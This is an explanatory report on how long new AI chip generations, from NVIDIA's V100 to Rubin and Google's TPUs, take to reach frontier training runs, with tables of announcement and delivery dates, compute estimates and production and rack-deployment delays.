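# How quickly new AI chip generations reach frontier training runs

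## Chip generations and the dates from which a lag is measured

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to multiply large matrices, the arithmetic that dominates neural network training. Most accelerators in use are data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip generation consists of all the chips that share one architecture. NVIDIA names each architecture after a scientist. The V100 of 2017 belongs to Volta, the A100 of 2020 to Ampere, the H100 of 2022 and its variant the H200 to Hopper, and the B200 and GB200 of 2024 to Blackwell. The newest architecture, Rubin, reached customers in mid-2026.

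Each generation is much faster than the one before, but the largest AI models do not benefit on launch day. Factories have to mass-produce the chips, data centers have to install them, and a developer has to decide to train on them. A chip's adoption lag is the time from its launch to its use in one of the largest training runs. Both "launch" and "use" can be defined in several ways, and the choice can change the measured lag for a single chip by more than a year.

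Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps databases of AI models and chips, calls a model a frontier model if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when its developer published it. A frontier run is a training run that produced such a model. The threshold rises every year, so a run that qualified in 2020 would be far too small today. Epoch AI's analysis covers 149 frontier models and the 14 chip designs that trained them. Designs older than the V100 trained an average of 2.1 frontier models each, while the V100 and its successors averaged 9.3, so the V100 is a sensible place to start measuring.

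### What a faster chip adds to a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. It is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance × utilization × time

Peak performance is the most operations per second that a chip can do. Real training runs reach only a fraction of it, called the utilization, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At the same utilization, 10,000 A100s, which peak at 312 trillion, would need 285 days to do as much. Finishing in 90 days would take about 31,700 A100s.

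A new generation raises performance per chip, but only for developers who have the new chips. To increase training compute, other developers have to get more of the old chips, use them more efficiently or train for longer.

| Chip (architecture) | Announcement | First customer deliveries | Months between | Dense 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | May 2017 | July 2017 | 2 | 125 |
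| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | by May 2020 | 0 | 312 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | October 2022 | 7 | 989 |
| B200, GB200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | late 2024 | about 8 | 2,250 (B200), 2,500 (GB200) |
| Rubin | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 | 4,000 |

One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. A chip's peak figure is the number of operations its circuits can do per clock cycle, multiplied by its clock speed. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices. Each core does 64 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Counting each step as two operations gives 81,920 operations per cycle, or 125 TFLOP/s at about 1.53 billion cycles per second. NVIDIA (2017) advertised 120 TFLOP/s in its launch announcement, which corresponds to a clock about 4% slower. The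 white paper NVIDIA (2017) issued that August gives 125, the figure later comparisons use.

Blackwell's peak throughput depends on how much power the chip gets and how well the data center can cool it. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, listed 1,750 TFLOP/s for the B100, 2,250 for the air-cooled B200 and 2,500 for the liquid-cooled GB200. The B100 was limited to 700 watts so that it would fit existing H100 systems. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* put the GB200 figure 153% above the H100's, which implies 989 TFLOP/s for the H100. It also noted that a Blackwell chip has about twice the silicon area of a Hopper chip, so the B200 gains only 14% per unit of area. The amount of silicon in one chip therefore differs between generations, and part of Blackwell's speedup per chip comes from its larger area.

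### Why peak figures compare only within one number format

Every peak in the table is for 16-bit numbers. A format with fewer bits per number is less precise, but it needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so the same chip can do more operations per second. Volta's tensor cores worked on 16-bit numbers, and by the Blackwell generation NVIDIA had added support for 4-bit ones. NVIDIA's specification page for Rubin lists 4,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit, 17,500 in 8-bit and 35,000 in 4-bit training, so the 4-bit peak is nearly nine times the 16-bit one.

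"Dense" means that the figure excludes the speedup from structured sparsity, a second source of inflated figures. Since Ampere, NVIDIA's chips have been able to do certain calculations faster when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, and makers often quote this higher rate.

Launch publicity regularly compares chip speeds across different number formats. When the A100 launched, Pressman (2020), in *Nvidia introduces new graphics chips aimed at speeding A.I. apps*, reported the company's claim of 312 trillion operations per second, 20 times the Volta line. Dividing 312 by 15.7, the V100's rate in 32-bit numbers, gives the factor of 20. Compared with the V100's 16-bit rate, the gain is 2.5 times.

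Rubin's advertised gains need the same care because they are for 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave 5 times Blackwell's speed for inference (running a finished model) and 3.5 times for training. The inference figure relies on a sparse specification for Rubin. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 and 1.8 times as fast as the B200, the smallest step in the table. The two advertised ratios imply a 4-bit rate of 10,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell. Blackwell's 8-bit rate is half that, so Rubin is 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit. The step to Rubin is therefore about twice as large for a developer who trains in 8-bit as for one who stays with 16-bit.

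The error compounds over several generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a claim about the rapid growth of GPU performance named after NVIDIA founder Jensen Huang, for using 16-bit figures for early chips and 4-bit figures for recent ones. The resulting rate of progress is nearly double their own estimate. They add that the gains from narrower formats cannot plausibly continue, which seems right because there are few bits left to cut below four. Using only 16-bit figures allows a fair comparison of the chips, but slightly understates the speed achieved in some recent runs, because it leaves out what developers gain by moving a run to 8 bits.

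### Seven dates in the life of a chip

Between the unveiling of a chip and the appearance of a frontier model trained on it, seven things happen, roughly in this order:

1. The maker announces the chip.
2. The first customers receive working units.
3. Cloud companies begin to rent the chip out.
4. Supply reaches volume, enough to fill clusters of tens of thousands of chips.
5. A developer starts a frontier run on it.
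6. The run ends.
7. The developer publishes the model.

Rubin has publicly passed the first four of these dates. NVIDIA launched it on January 5, 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), but the hardware was not yet shipping (ServeTheHome, 2026). Cloud providers were receiving the first racks by June 17, according to *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026). Each is a rack-scale system, a cabinet of 72 GPUs wired to act as one unit. The cloud company CoreWeave was offering Rubin to customers by October 1, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026).

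Rubin began shipping in volume at about the same time. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in about $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On December 1, an NVIDIA vice president put shipments at more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

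Even a single item on the list can be hard to date to the day. For Rubin's first delivery, Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that racks were already running at four cloud companies on July 22, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* dated the first revenue shipments to August. The V100's first delivery is even harder to date. TOP500's *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs Into the Wild* described NVIDIA giving the first units to 15 research institutions at a conference in July 2017. Feldman (2017) reported in *NVIDIA Ships First Volta DGX-1* that the first V100 version of the DGX-1, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU computer, went to a medical data center in Boston in early September. The big server makers announced their own V100 machines only at the end of that month. Until then, Feldman (2017) wrote in *Server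 Vendors Jump on Volta GPU Bandwagon*, the chips had gone to a handful of research groups.

The delivery dates in the table are the earliest on which anyone outside NVIDIA had the hardware. They are consistent, but too early to mark when a frontier run could start, because nobody trains a frontier model on a few dozen chips. The Next Platform's *Volta GPU Accelerators Hit The Streets* made the same complaint about the V100, saying that an announcement is not "real" until buyers beyond the elite early adopters can get the hardware.

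Announcements are easier to date, but the maker chooses when to make them. NVIDIA usually saves major chips for its spring developer conference, but TechSpot (2026) noted that it unveiled Rubin months earlier than that, in January 2026. The public had already heard of the chip by then. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform*, a weak source, places the first announcement at the 2025 conference, and measuring from there would add about ten months to any lag. By contrast, when NVIDIA (2020) announced the A100 on May 14, 2020, it said the chip was already in full production and shipping to customers.

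### Two lags, and what the H100 does to them

Two measures of lag are enough for most purposes. The announcement-to-publication lag is the time from a chip's public announcement to the publication of the first frontier model trained on it. The delivery-to-start lag is the time from the first customer deliveries of the chip to the start of the first frontier training run on it.

The choice of start date alone can change the H100's measured lag by twelve months. NVIDIA announced the chip in March 2022 and promised complete systems for the third quarter, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX H100 'AI Infrastructure' Systems* (2022), but it missed that date. On September 20 it declared the chip in full production, with the first partner products due in October, in a release reprinted as insideHPC's *NVIDIA Hopper in Full Production* (2022). NVIDIA's own DGX machines slipped to the first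 quarter of 2023, according to Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production*. At the time of NVIDIA's March 2023 conference, the chip was in limited availability at Oracle, and Amazon's large H100 clusters were still to come, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA and Partners Unveil New Hopper-Based Products and Services*. The lag could therefore be measured from March 2022, October 2022 or March 2023.

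Suppose a developer starts a frontier run on H100s in June 2023, trains for three months and publishes the model three months later, in December. The announcement-to-publication lag is 21 months, and the delivery-to-start lag is 8. The lags differ by 13 months only because they use different start and end dates. The difference is made up of the 7 months after the announcement before any customer had an H100, 3 months of training, and 3 months between the end of training and publication.

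The longer measure is practical because both of its dates are public. Developers seldom disclose when a run began, so the start usually has to be estimated from the publication date and a guess at the length of training. But the longer measure distorts comparisons between generations. NVIDIA announced the A100 when deliveries were already under way, but announced the H100 about seven months before deliveries began. If developers had taken equally long after delivery to release a frontier model trained on each chip, the H100 would still look about seven months slower. The delivery-to-start lag removes that distortion and is closer to what most people mean by the question, which is how long the industry takes to start training on a chip once it can buy one.

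### First use, majority use and last use

Both lags end at the first frontier model trained on the new generation. A single well-supplied developer can set that date, perhaps a year before its rivals have enough of the new chips to follow. Majority use comes later, when more than half of new frontier models are trained on the new generation or something newer. It better indicates when faster hardware raises frontier compute in general, but measuring it requires knowing which chip trained nearly every model, and developers do not always disclose this. In its check for missing data, Epoch AI could identify the hardware for only 64 of 88 frontier models. It judged that 15 of the remaining 24 could not affect its results, which left 9 that might.

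Epoch AI's analysis measures last use, the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. For five designs from the V100 onward, the median is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5. This figure describes how long a chip stays useful for frontier training, not how soon it is adopted. A chip might enter frontier training within months of its release and still have a last use four years after release. The figure also slightly overstates a chip's working life, since weeks or months often pass between the end of training and publication. Epoch AI treats a chip as retired after seven months without a new frontier model trained on it. In its data, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were no longer than that, so a late return is unlikely but possible.

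## How long frontier runs took to reach each chip generation

The first well-documented frontier model trained on the V100 appeared 28 months after NVIDIA announced the chip. The gap was 17 months for the A100 and 20 months for the H100. For Blackwell, it is either 21 or 30 months, depending on whether one counts a model that may have used the new chips for only part of its training.

| Chip | Model | Published | Chips used | Announcement to publication (months) | First delivery to start of run (months, estimated) |
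|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 512 | 28 | 24 |
| V100 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | undisclosed | 36 | about 30 |
| A100 | Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 2,240 to 3,360 | 17 | 14 |
| A100 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 25,000 (outside estimate) | 34 | 24 |
| H100 | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 5,000 | 20 | 11 |
| H100 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | up to 16,384 | 28 | 15 to 18 |
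| Blackwell | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | undisclosed, together with Hopper | 21 | unknown |
| Blackwell | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | undisclosed | 23 | unknown |
| Blackwell | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than 100,000 | 30 | 13 to 16 |

The last column comes from estimating how long each run took and counting back. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Dividing the total number of operations by the speed of the cluster gives the length of the run.

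### V100: two years of smaller models first

Researchers started using the V100 quickly. The first V100 entry in Epoch AI's list of notable models dates from late January 2018, about six months after the first deliveries. Models on the list can be of any size, as long as they are highly cited or state of the art.

The earliest V100 run that clearly counts as a frontier run produced Megatron-LM, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters that NVIDIA researchers published in September 2019. They trained it on 512 V100s with about 157 billion tokens, so its training compute was around 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Very few runs had passed 10²² FLOP by then, and most of those produced game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, so Megatron-LM was very probably among the ten largest runs to date. At the speed NVIDIA reported for the cluster, the run took about a week, so it must have started in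 the summer of 2019, two years after the first deliveries.

OpenAI published GPT-3, the model most people associate with the V100, on May 28, 2020, two weeks after NVIDIA announced the chip's successor, the A100. OpenAI reported using V100s in a Microsoft cluster but gave no chip count. Training the model's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, some 40 times as much as Megatron-LM. The training text included web pages collected as late as 2019, which suggests that the run began around the start of 2020, about 30 months after the first V100s reached customers.

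The long V100 lag probably has more to do with low demand than with the chip. In 2017 and 2018, few developers attempted very large runs on GPUs, and Google trained its largest language models on TPUs. Developers in those years also did not always name their GPUs, so an earlier V100 frontier run may exist, and the 28 months are best treated as an upper limit.

### A100: a supplier trains first

For the A100, both lags start in May 2020. NVIDIA and Microsoft presented Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model, in October 2021. They trained it on NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, which had 560 eight-GPU machines. They reported training speeds for 280 to 420 of these machines, or 2,240 to 3,360 A100s.

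Those speeds give a fairly good estimate of the run's length. Each training step covered about 3.9 million tokens and took 44 seconds on the larger number of machines or 60 seconds on the smaller. Training on 270 billion tokens would therefore take about 69,000 steps, or between five and seven weeks. That is consistent with a start in July or August 2021, some 14 months after the first deliveries. No customer had better access to A100s than NVIDIA itself, so a chip shortage is unlikely to explain most of that delay.

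Another A100 model may have come out two months earlier. AI21 Labs published Jurassic-1 Jumbo on August 11, 2021. It had 178 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly as much compute as GPT-3, easily enough to make the top ten. Epoch AI's count of A100 models rises by one at almost exactly that date. If the added model is Jurassic-1, the A100's lag from announcement to publication is 15 months.

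GPT-4 followed in March 2023, 34 months after the A100's announcement. OpenAI withheld the hardware and training compute from its technical report, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI did disclose that training finished in August 2022, so a run of about three months would have started in May 2022, two years after the first A100 deliveries. Seven months of the 34-month lag, about a fifth, came between the end of training and publication and had nothing to do with chips.

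### H100: slow to arrive, quick to reach a frontier run

Inflection AI announced Inflection-2 on November 22, 2023. It trained the model on 5,000 H100s, partly in 8-bit arithmetic, and reported using about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, that much compute takes 58 days. Inflection announced the model as soon as training ended, so the run probably began in September 2023, 11 months after the first H100 deliveries, which is the shortest lag in the table.

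The announcement-to-publication lag gives a different picture: 20 months, three longer than the A100's, because NVIDIA announced the H100 well before delivering it.

Inflection-2 is also the first H100 model of any kind in Epoch AI's list, so there was no gap between the chip's first use for a notable model and its first frontier run. That gap was about 20 months for the V100, ending with Megatron-LM, and about six months for the A100, from the first entry in April 2021 to Megatron-Turing NLG. Frontier developers seem to have gone from being among the last to use a new chip to being among the first.

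Counting Inflection's previous model, Inflection-1, released in June 2023, would cut the H100's lag to 15 months. Inflection said it had trained that model on thousands of H100s as well. But it compared Inflection-1 with models whose training compute did not exceed that of Google's PaLM from 2022, which would put it near the edge of the top ten in mid-2023, and perhaps outside it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the best-documented large training run on H100s. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.84 million GPU-hours on up to 16,384 H100s, which implies at least 78 days of training. Meta said in mid-April 2024 that the model was still training, so the run probably started between January and April, 15 to 18 months after the first H100 deliveries. Inflection had used H100s for a frontier run some months earlier, with less than a third as many chips.

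### When the new chip overtakes the old one

Epoch AI's counts also roughly indicate when a chip generation takes over. The figures below are counts of new notable models per half-year, most of them too small to be frontier models.

| Half-year | New models on the older chip | New models on the newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2021 | V100: 14 | A100: 2 |
| July to December 2021 | V100: 8 | A100: 11 |
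| January to June 2024 | A100: 7 | H100: 5 |
| July to December 2024 | A100: 4 | H100: 12 |

Among notable models in general, the A100 overtook the V100 in the second half of 2021, 14 to 19 months after it was announced and first shipped. The H100 overtook the A100 in the second half of 2024, 28 to 33 months after its announcement and 21 to 26 months after the first deliveries. The H100 therefore took over more slowly than the A100 had, even though a frontier developer started training on it sooner.

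Once in use, the A100 and H100 spread at about the same pace. Twelve months after the first notable model trained on each chip, the A100 and H100 had each been used for 16 such models, and the V100 for seven. These counts are small and include only models whose hardware Epoch AI could identify. The H100 took over more slowly mostly because it started later.

### Blackwell: what "trained on" covers

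For the older chips, a developer usually published a paper about one large run on one cluster. The evidence for Blackwell is mainly short statements by OpenAI and NVIDIA, where "trained" can mean several things.

Training a current model has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the developer shapes the pretrained model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A developer can pretrain on old chips, post-train on new ones and truthfully say that it trained the model on the new generation.

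It is unclear which chips OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI had trained and deployed the model on systems including both Hopper and GB200 NVL72, but did not specify which chips were used for each stage of training, or even which were used for training rather than deployment. OpenAI plausibly pretrained on Hopper and used the GB200s later, but NVIDIA's statement is also consistent with pretraining on both. When Epoch AI estimates trends in chip speed, it excludes models linked to more than one type of hardware because no single chip speed applies to them.

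NVIDIA makes a stronger claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, saying that OpenAI trained and served it entirely on GB200 NVL72. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster 'Agentic' Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports a similar statement from OpenAI. But the model came two months after GPT-5.2 and combined the abilities of GPT-5.2 and its coding version. If OpenAI built it by training one of them further, "entirely" may refer only to the added training. Epoch AI's frontier list excludes models fine-tuned from an existing base model, so in that case GPT-5.3-Codex would not qualify for the list.

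It is also unclear whether the GPT-5 series belongs at the frontier by compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.2 could still be in the top ten, since a model can use less compute than GPT-4.5 and rank there, but a high version number is not evidence of a record training run.

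OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). That was 25 months after the Blackwell announcement. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained the model at its data center in Abilene, Texas, which runs GB200 systems. At least one stage of training therefore almost certainly used Blackwell hardware, though OpenAI did not say which.

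GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI on September 3, 2026, is the first of these models with a clear statement about pretraining. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at its Stargate data center in Texas, a first for OpenAI. His statement was reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's largest training run so far, which is enough for practical purposes to count it as a frontier run.

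NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, identified the chip type in a post on X, writing that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". "Grace Blackwell" fits both the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, and Huang did not say which. The number matches the GPU count that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, so the system had about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs each. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* refers to GPUs in its headline but to 100,000 racks in its text, which would be 7.2 million GPUs.

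At 40% utilization, 100,000 GB200 GPUs would perform about 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to repeat all of Llama 3.1 405B's training in four and a half days.

OpenAI has not said when Astra's pretraining began. If pretraining lasted three months, and post-training and testing took another three to six, it began between December 2025 and March 2026, 13 to 16 months after the first Blackwell deliveries in late 2024. The earlier date is perhaps more likely because, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests. Brockman agreed when Stratechery's interviewer suggested that a "hard pickup" with NVIDIA's hardware had held up very large models.

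Elon Musk's company xAI may have used Blackwell chips in a frontier training run before OpenAI did. Musk wrote in July 2025 that xAI had 30,000 GB200s running among the 230,000 GPUs it used to train its Grok models. If a Grok model from the second half of 2025 used them for a substantial part of its training, Blackwell's lag would be under 21 months. Musk did not link the GB200s to a particular model in that post.

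NVIDIA announced the later GB300 in March 2025. Its *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026) says that Meta trained Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, on GB300 NVL72 racks. The lag would be 19 months, but it is doubtful that this was a frontier run. The model activates only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about a tenth of the compute it took in Llama 3.1 405B. To match Llama's training compute in pretraining, Meta would have needed about 150 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as it used for Llama. Heavy reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference. NVIDIA doesn't say how many chips Meta used or for which stage of training.

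### Google's TPUs

Google installs its TPUs in its own data centers and trains its own models on them, so it can start a run before outsiders can rent the hardware. It also decides when to announce each chip.

| TPU | Announced | Open to cloud customers | First large Google models known to use it | Announcement to publication (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | May 2021 | May 2022 (preview) | GLaM, December 2021; PaLM, April 2022 | 7; 11 |
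| v5p | December 2023 | during 2024 | Gemini 2.5, March 2025 | 15 |
| v6e (Trillium) | May 2024 | October 2024 (preview), December 2024 (general) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 7 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | April 2025 | November 2025 (general) | undisclosed | unknown |

Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips and published it in April 2022, a month before the chips became available to cloud customers in public preview. The run took about two months, so it began well before the preview.

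Google had an earlier frontier model on the chip, however: GLaM, published in December 2021, which used 1,024 TPU v4s. It activates about 97 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 600 billion tokens. That comes to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 and enough for the top ten at the time. Counting GLaM shortens the lag from announcement to publication to seven months and puts the first frontier use at least five months before public access.

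Google's chips also reached smaller models sooner after announcement than NVIDIA's did. In Epoch AI's list, the first notable model trained on TPU v3 came seven months after Google announced the chip, and the first on TPU v4 came six months after. For NVIDIA's chips, the gap was eight months for the V100, 11 for the A100 and 20 for the H100.

Google's advantage is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because Google uses its chips internally before announcing them. The announcement date is therefore a poor proxy for delivery. Google's engineers wrote in 2023 that TPU v4 had been in use inside the company since 2020. The gap from then to GLaM was between one and two years, similar to the gaps for the A100 and H100.

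Google made its Trillium chip generally available on December 11, 2024, the same day it released Gemini 2.0 Flash, and said it had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0. The training must have come before general availability, and probably before the October preview too. This may not have been a frontier run, because Google has not published the model's training compute and its Flash models are its smaller, faster ones.

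Gemini 2.5 came three months later but was trained on an older chip. According to Google's technical report, it was the first model family trained on TPU v5p, which Google had announced 15 months earlier. So even Google, which has first claim on its own chips, did not move each new model to the newest one.

There is no usable date for Ironwood. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month the chip became generally available, and says in the model's documentation only that it trained the model on TPUs. Google could have used Ironwood before its public release, or it could have used Trillium or v5p. Either would fit its past practice.

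### How much developers disclose

Gaps like those in the Blackwell and Ironwood records are common. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of training hardware in the description pages, linked papers and code of the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. They found no sign of the chips used for more than 40% of the models. They found signs of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

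That 40% is a poor guide to frontier runs, because popular downloads are mostly open models, many of them small, whose developers often publish code that shows which hardware they used. For closed models, Ríos and colleagues give a better figure from Epoch AI's database, which lists training hardware for only 38% of the notable ones. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose which chips trained which model. The statements about Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex are partial exceptions, and some of their detail comes from NVIDIA.

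Even positive evidence about a run's chips is often too imprecise to measure a lag. Ríos and colleagues treated a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as strong evidence. But CUDA runs on every chip from the V100 to Rubin, so a mention of it identifies the maker but not the generation.

A record built from NVIDIA's announcements probably makes the move to new hardware look faster and more complete than it was, because NVIDIA has much more reason to publicize the first models trained on its newest chips than a large run on the previous generation. It does sometimes name older chips. For example, NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI had trained its open-weight models of August 2025 on H100s, nearly three years after the first H100 deliveries.

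Missing information can make the measured lag look too long if an early run was never disclosed, or too short if a model's developer used the new chips only for post-training. The first error is the main worry for the V100, A100 and H100, while either error could affect the Blackwell estimate.

### Whether the lag has shortened

The time from a chip's announcement to publication fell from 28 months for the V100 to 17 for the A100, assuming no earlier V100 run went unnoticed. There has been no clear trend since. Announcement to publication took 20 months for the H100 and at least 21 for Blackwell on the known record. The time from delivery to the start of training was about 14 months for the A100, about 11 for the H100 and perhaps 13 to 16 for Astra. A single undisclosed run could reverse the order of any of these figures, so differences of three or four months between generations mean little.

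The best-known runs on each chip came later, at similar intervals after the chip's announcement. GPT-3 appeared 36 months after the V100's announcement and GPT-4 34 months after the A100's. xAI published Grok 3, trained on a very large Hopper cluster, 35 months after the H100's. Astra arrived 30 months after Blackwell's. A larger Blackwell run may follow, because Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer.

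The lag has stayed flat while frontier runs have grown much larger. Megatron-LM was a frontier run with 512 V100s. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 3,000 A100s, and Inflection-2 used 5,000 H100s. Astra used more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, nearly 200 times as many chips as Megatron-LM. The industry now gets a fixed number of new chips into one training run much faster, but frontier runs have grown quickly enough to offset that gain.

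## What happens between a chip's launch and its first large run

Many companies have work to do between a chip's announcement and the release of the first frontier model trained on it. NVIDIA has to finish the design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has to produce the chips in volume. Server makers build them into racks, and someone has to supply a building with enough power and cooling. A developer can then install a cluster, test it, train a model on it and release the model. The durations below are rough because they are based on a handful of cases.

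| Stage | Usual length | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Final design fixes, up to first deliveries | 0 to 8 months after announcement | nothing |
| Production ramp, including rack assembly | 3 to 7 months | a design that works |
| Building and powering a large site | 12 to 24 months | nothing; it can start before the chip exists |
| Installation and testing | 3 to 6 months | racks and a usable building |
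| Software tuning | a year or more | sample chips; it continues during and after the run |
| Training run | 1 to 4 months | enough working chips |
| Post-training, evaluation and release | 0 to 7 months | the end of pretraining |

### Design fixes and the production ramp

NVIDIA can announce a chip before its design is final, as it did with Blackwell. It presented the GB200 NVL72 rack in March 2024 and shipped samples to customers in the quarter that ended in July. At the start of August, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) cited a report from the news site The Information that design flaws would delay the chips. NVIDIA had told Microsoft about the delay that week.

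The trouble with Blackwell was mainly in its packaging, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024). A Blackwell GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon with stacks of memory beside them. In older packages, all of these parts sit on a single slab of silicon, but such slabs are brittle and get harder to handle as they get larger. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use TSMC's CoWoS-L method, which replaces the slab with an organic layer containing small silicon bridges. These materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can warp the package. The bridges must also be placed very precisely, because the link between the two halves of the GPU carries 10 terabytes per second.

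Patel and colleagues repeated rumors that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges and the chip's top metal layers. In late August, NVIDIA's finance chief confirmed only that the company had changed the GPU's mask, the template for printing the circuits, to increase the share of chips that work (The Next Platform, 2024). Jensen Huang added that the chip had needed no functional changes. The two accounts are compatible because new wiring in the top layers requires a new mask but need not change what the chip does.

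Even after the design was corrected, TSMC had too little CoWoS-L capacity to meet its and NVIDIA's target of more than a million chips a quarter. It was building a new plant and converting lines that used the older packaging method, so output would rise in jumps. Patel and colleagues predicted that the flaw would reduce volumes more than it delayed the first shipments, and that NVIDIA would sell Hopper chips for longer to fill the gap.

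The first shipments slipped only a little. NVIDIA had scheduled NVL72 servers for early November 2024, moved them to January, and then brought them forward to about the first week of December, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*. The servers did not ship in volume until spring 2025.

Ramping up a new chip normally takes several months, even when the chip has no flaw. A later SemiAnalysis article dates the start of the H100's mass deployment to around January 2023 in one passage and to May 2023 in another, which is three to seven months after the first deliveries. Rubin took about four months.

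### From chips to working racks

Large H100 clusters were built mainly from servers with eight GPUs. The NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, is much harder to make. It draws about 125 kilowatts, while most data centers were set up for 12 to 20 kilowatts per cabinet. In August 2024 Patel and colleagues already knew of overheating, faulty power delivery and leaking coolant connectors, but they were too optimistic in considering most of these problems minor.

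DatacenterDynamics wrote that by late 2024 the GPUs were reportedly overheating when 72 of them ran together, and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers for several changes to the rack. In January 2025 The Information, citing three people at suppliers and two customers, reported that the first racks to reach customers overheated and had faults in the links between chips. It added that such defects are common in new chips. Reuters' *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (2025) repeated the report that NVIDIA's top customers were delaying orders, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025) named Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. All of this coverage goes back to one outlet, but the rack makers' later statements are consistent with it.

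In May 2025 the suppliers told the Financial Times that they had spent several months working on overheating, leaks, software bugs and bad connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. They said rack shipments began at the end of March 2025, although customers had evidently received some racks by January, probably a small first batch. Regular shipments began almost five months after the original date of early November.

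One analyst blamed NVIDIA for giving its suppliers too little time. For the GB300, the next version, NVIDIA reportedly went back to the GB200's circuit board after two suppliers had trouble installing a new design. The new board would have made repairs easier by letting operators replace a single faulty GPU, but NVIDIA gave it up to get the racks out sooner.

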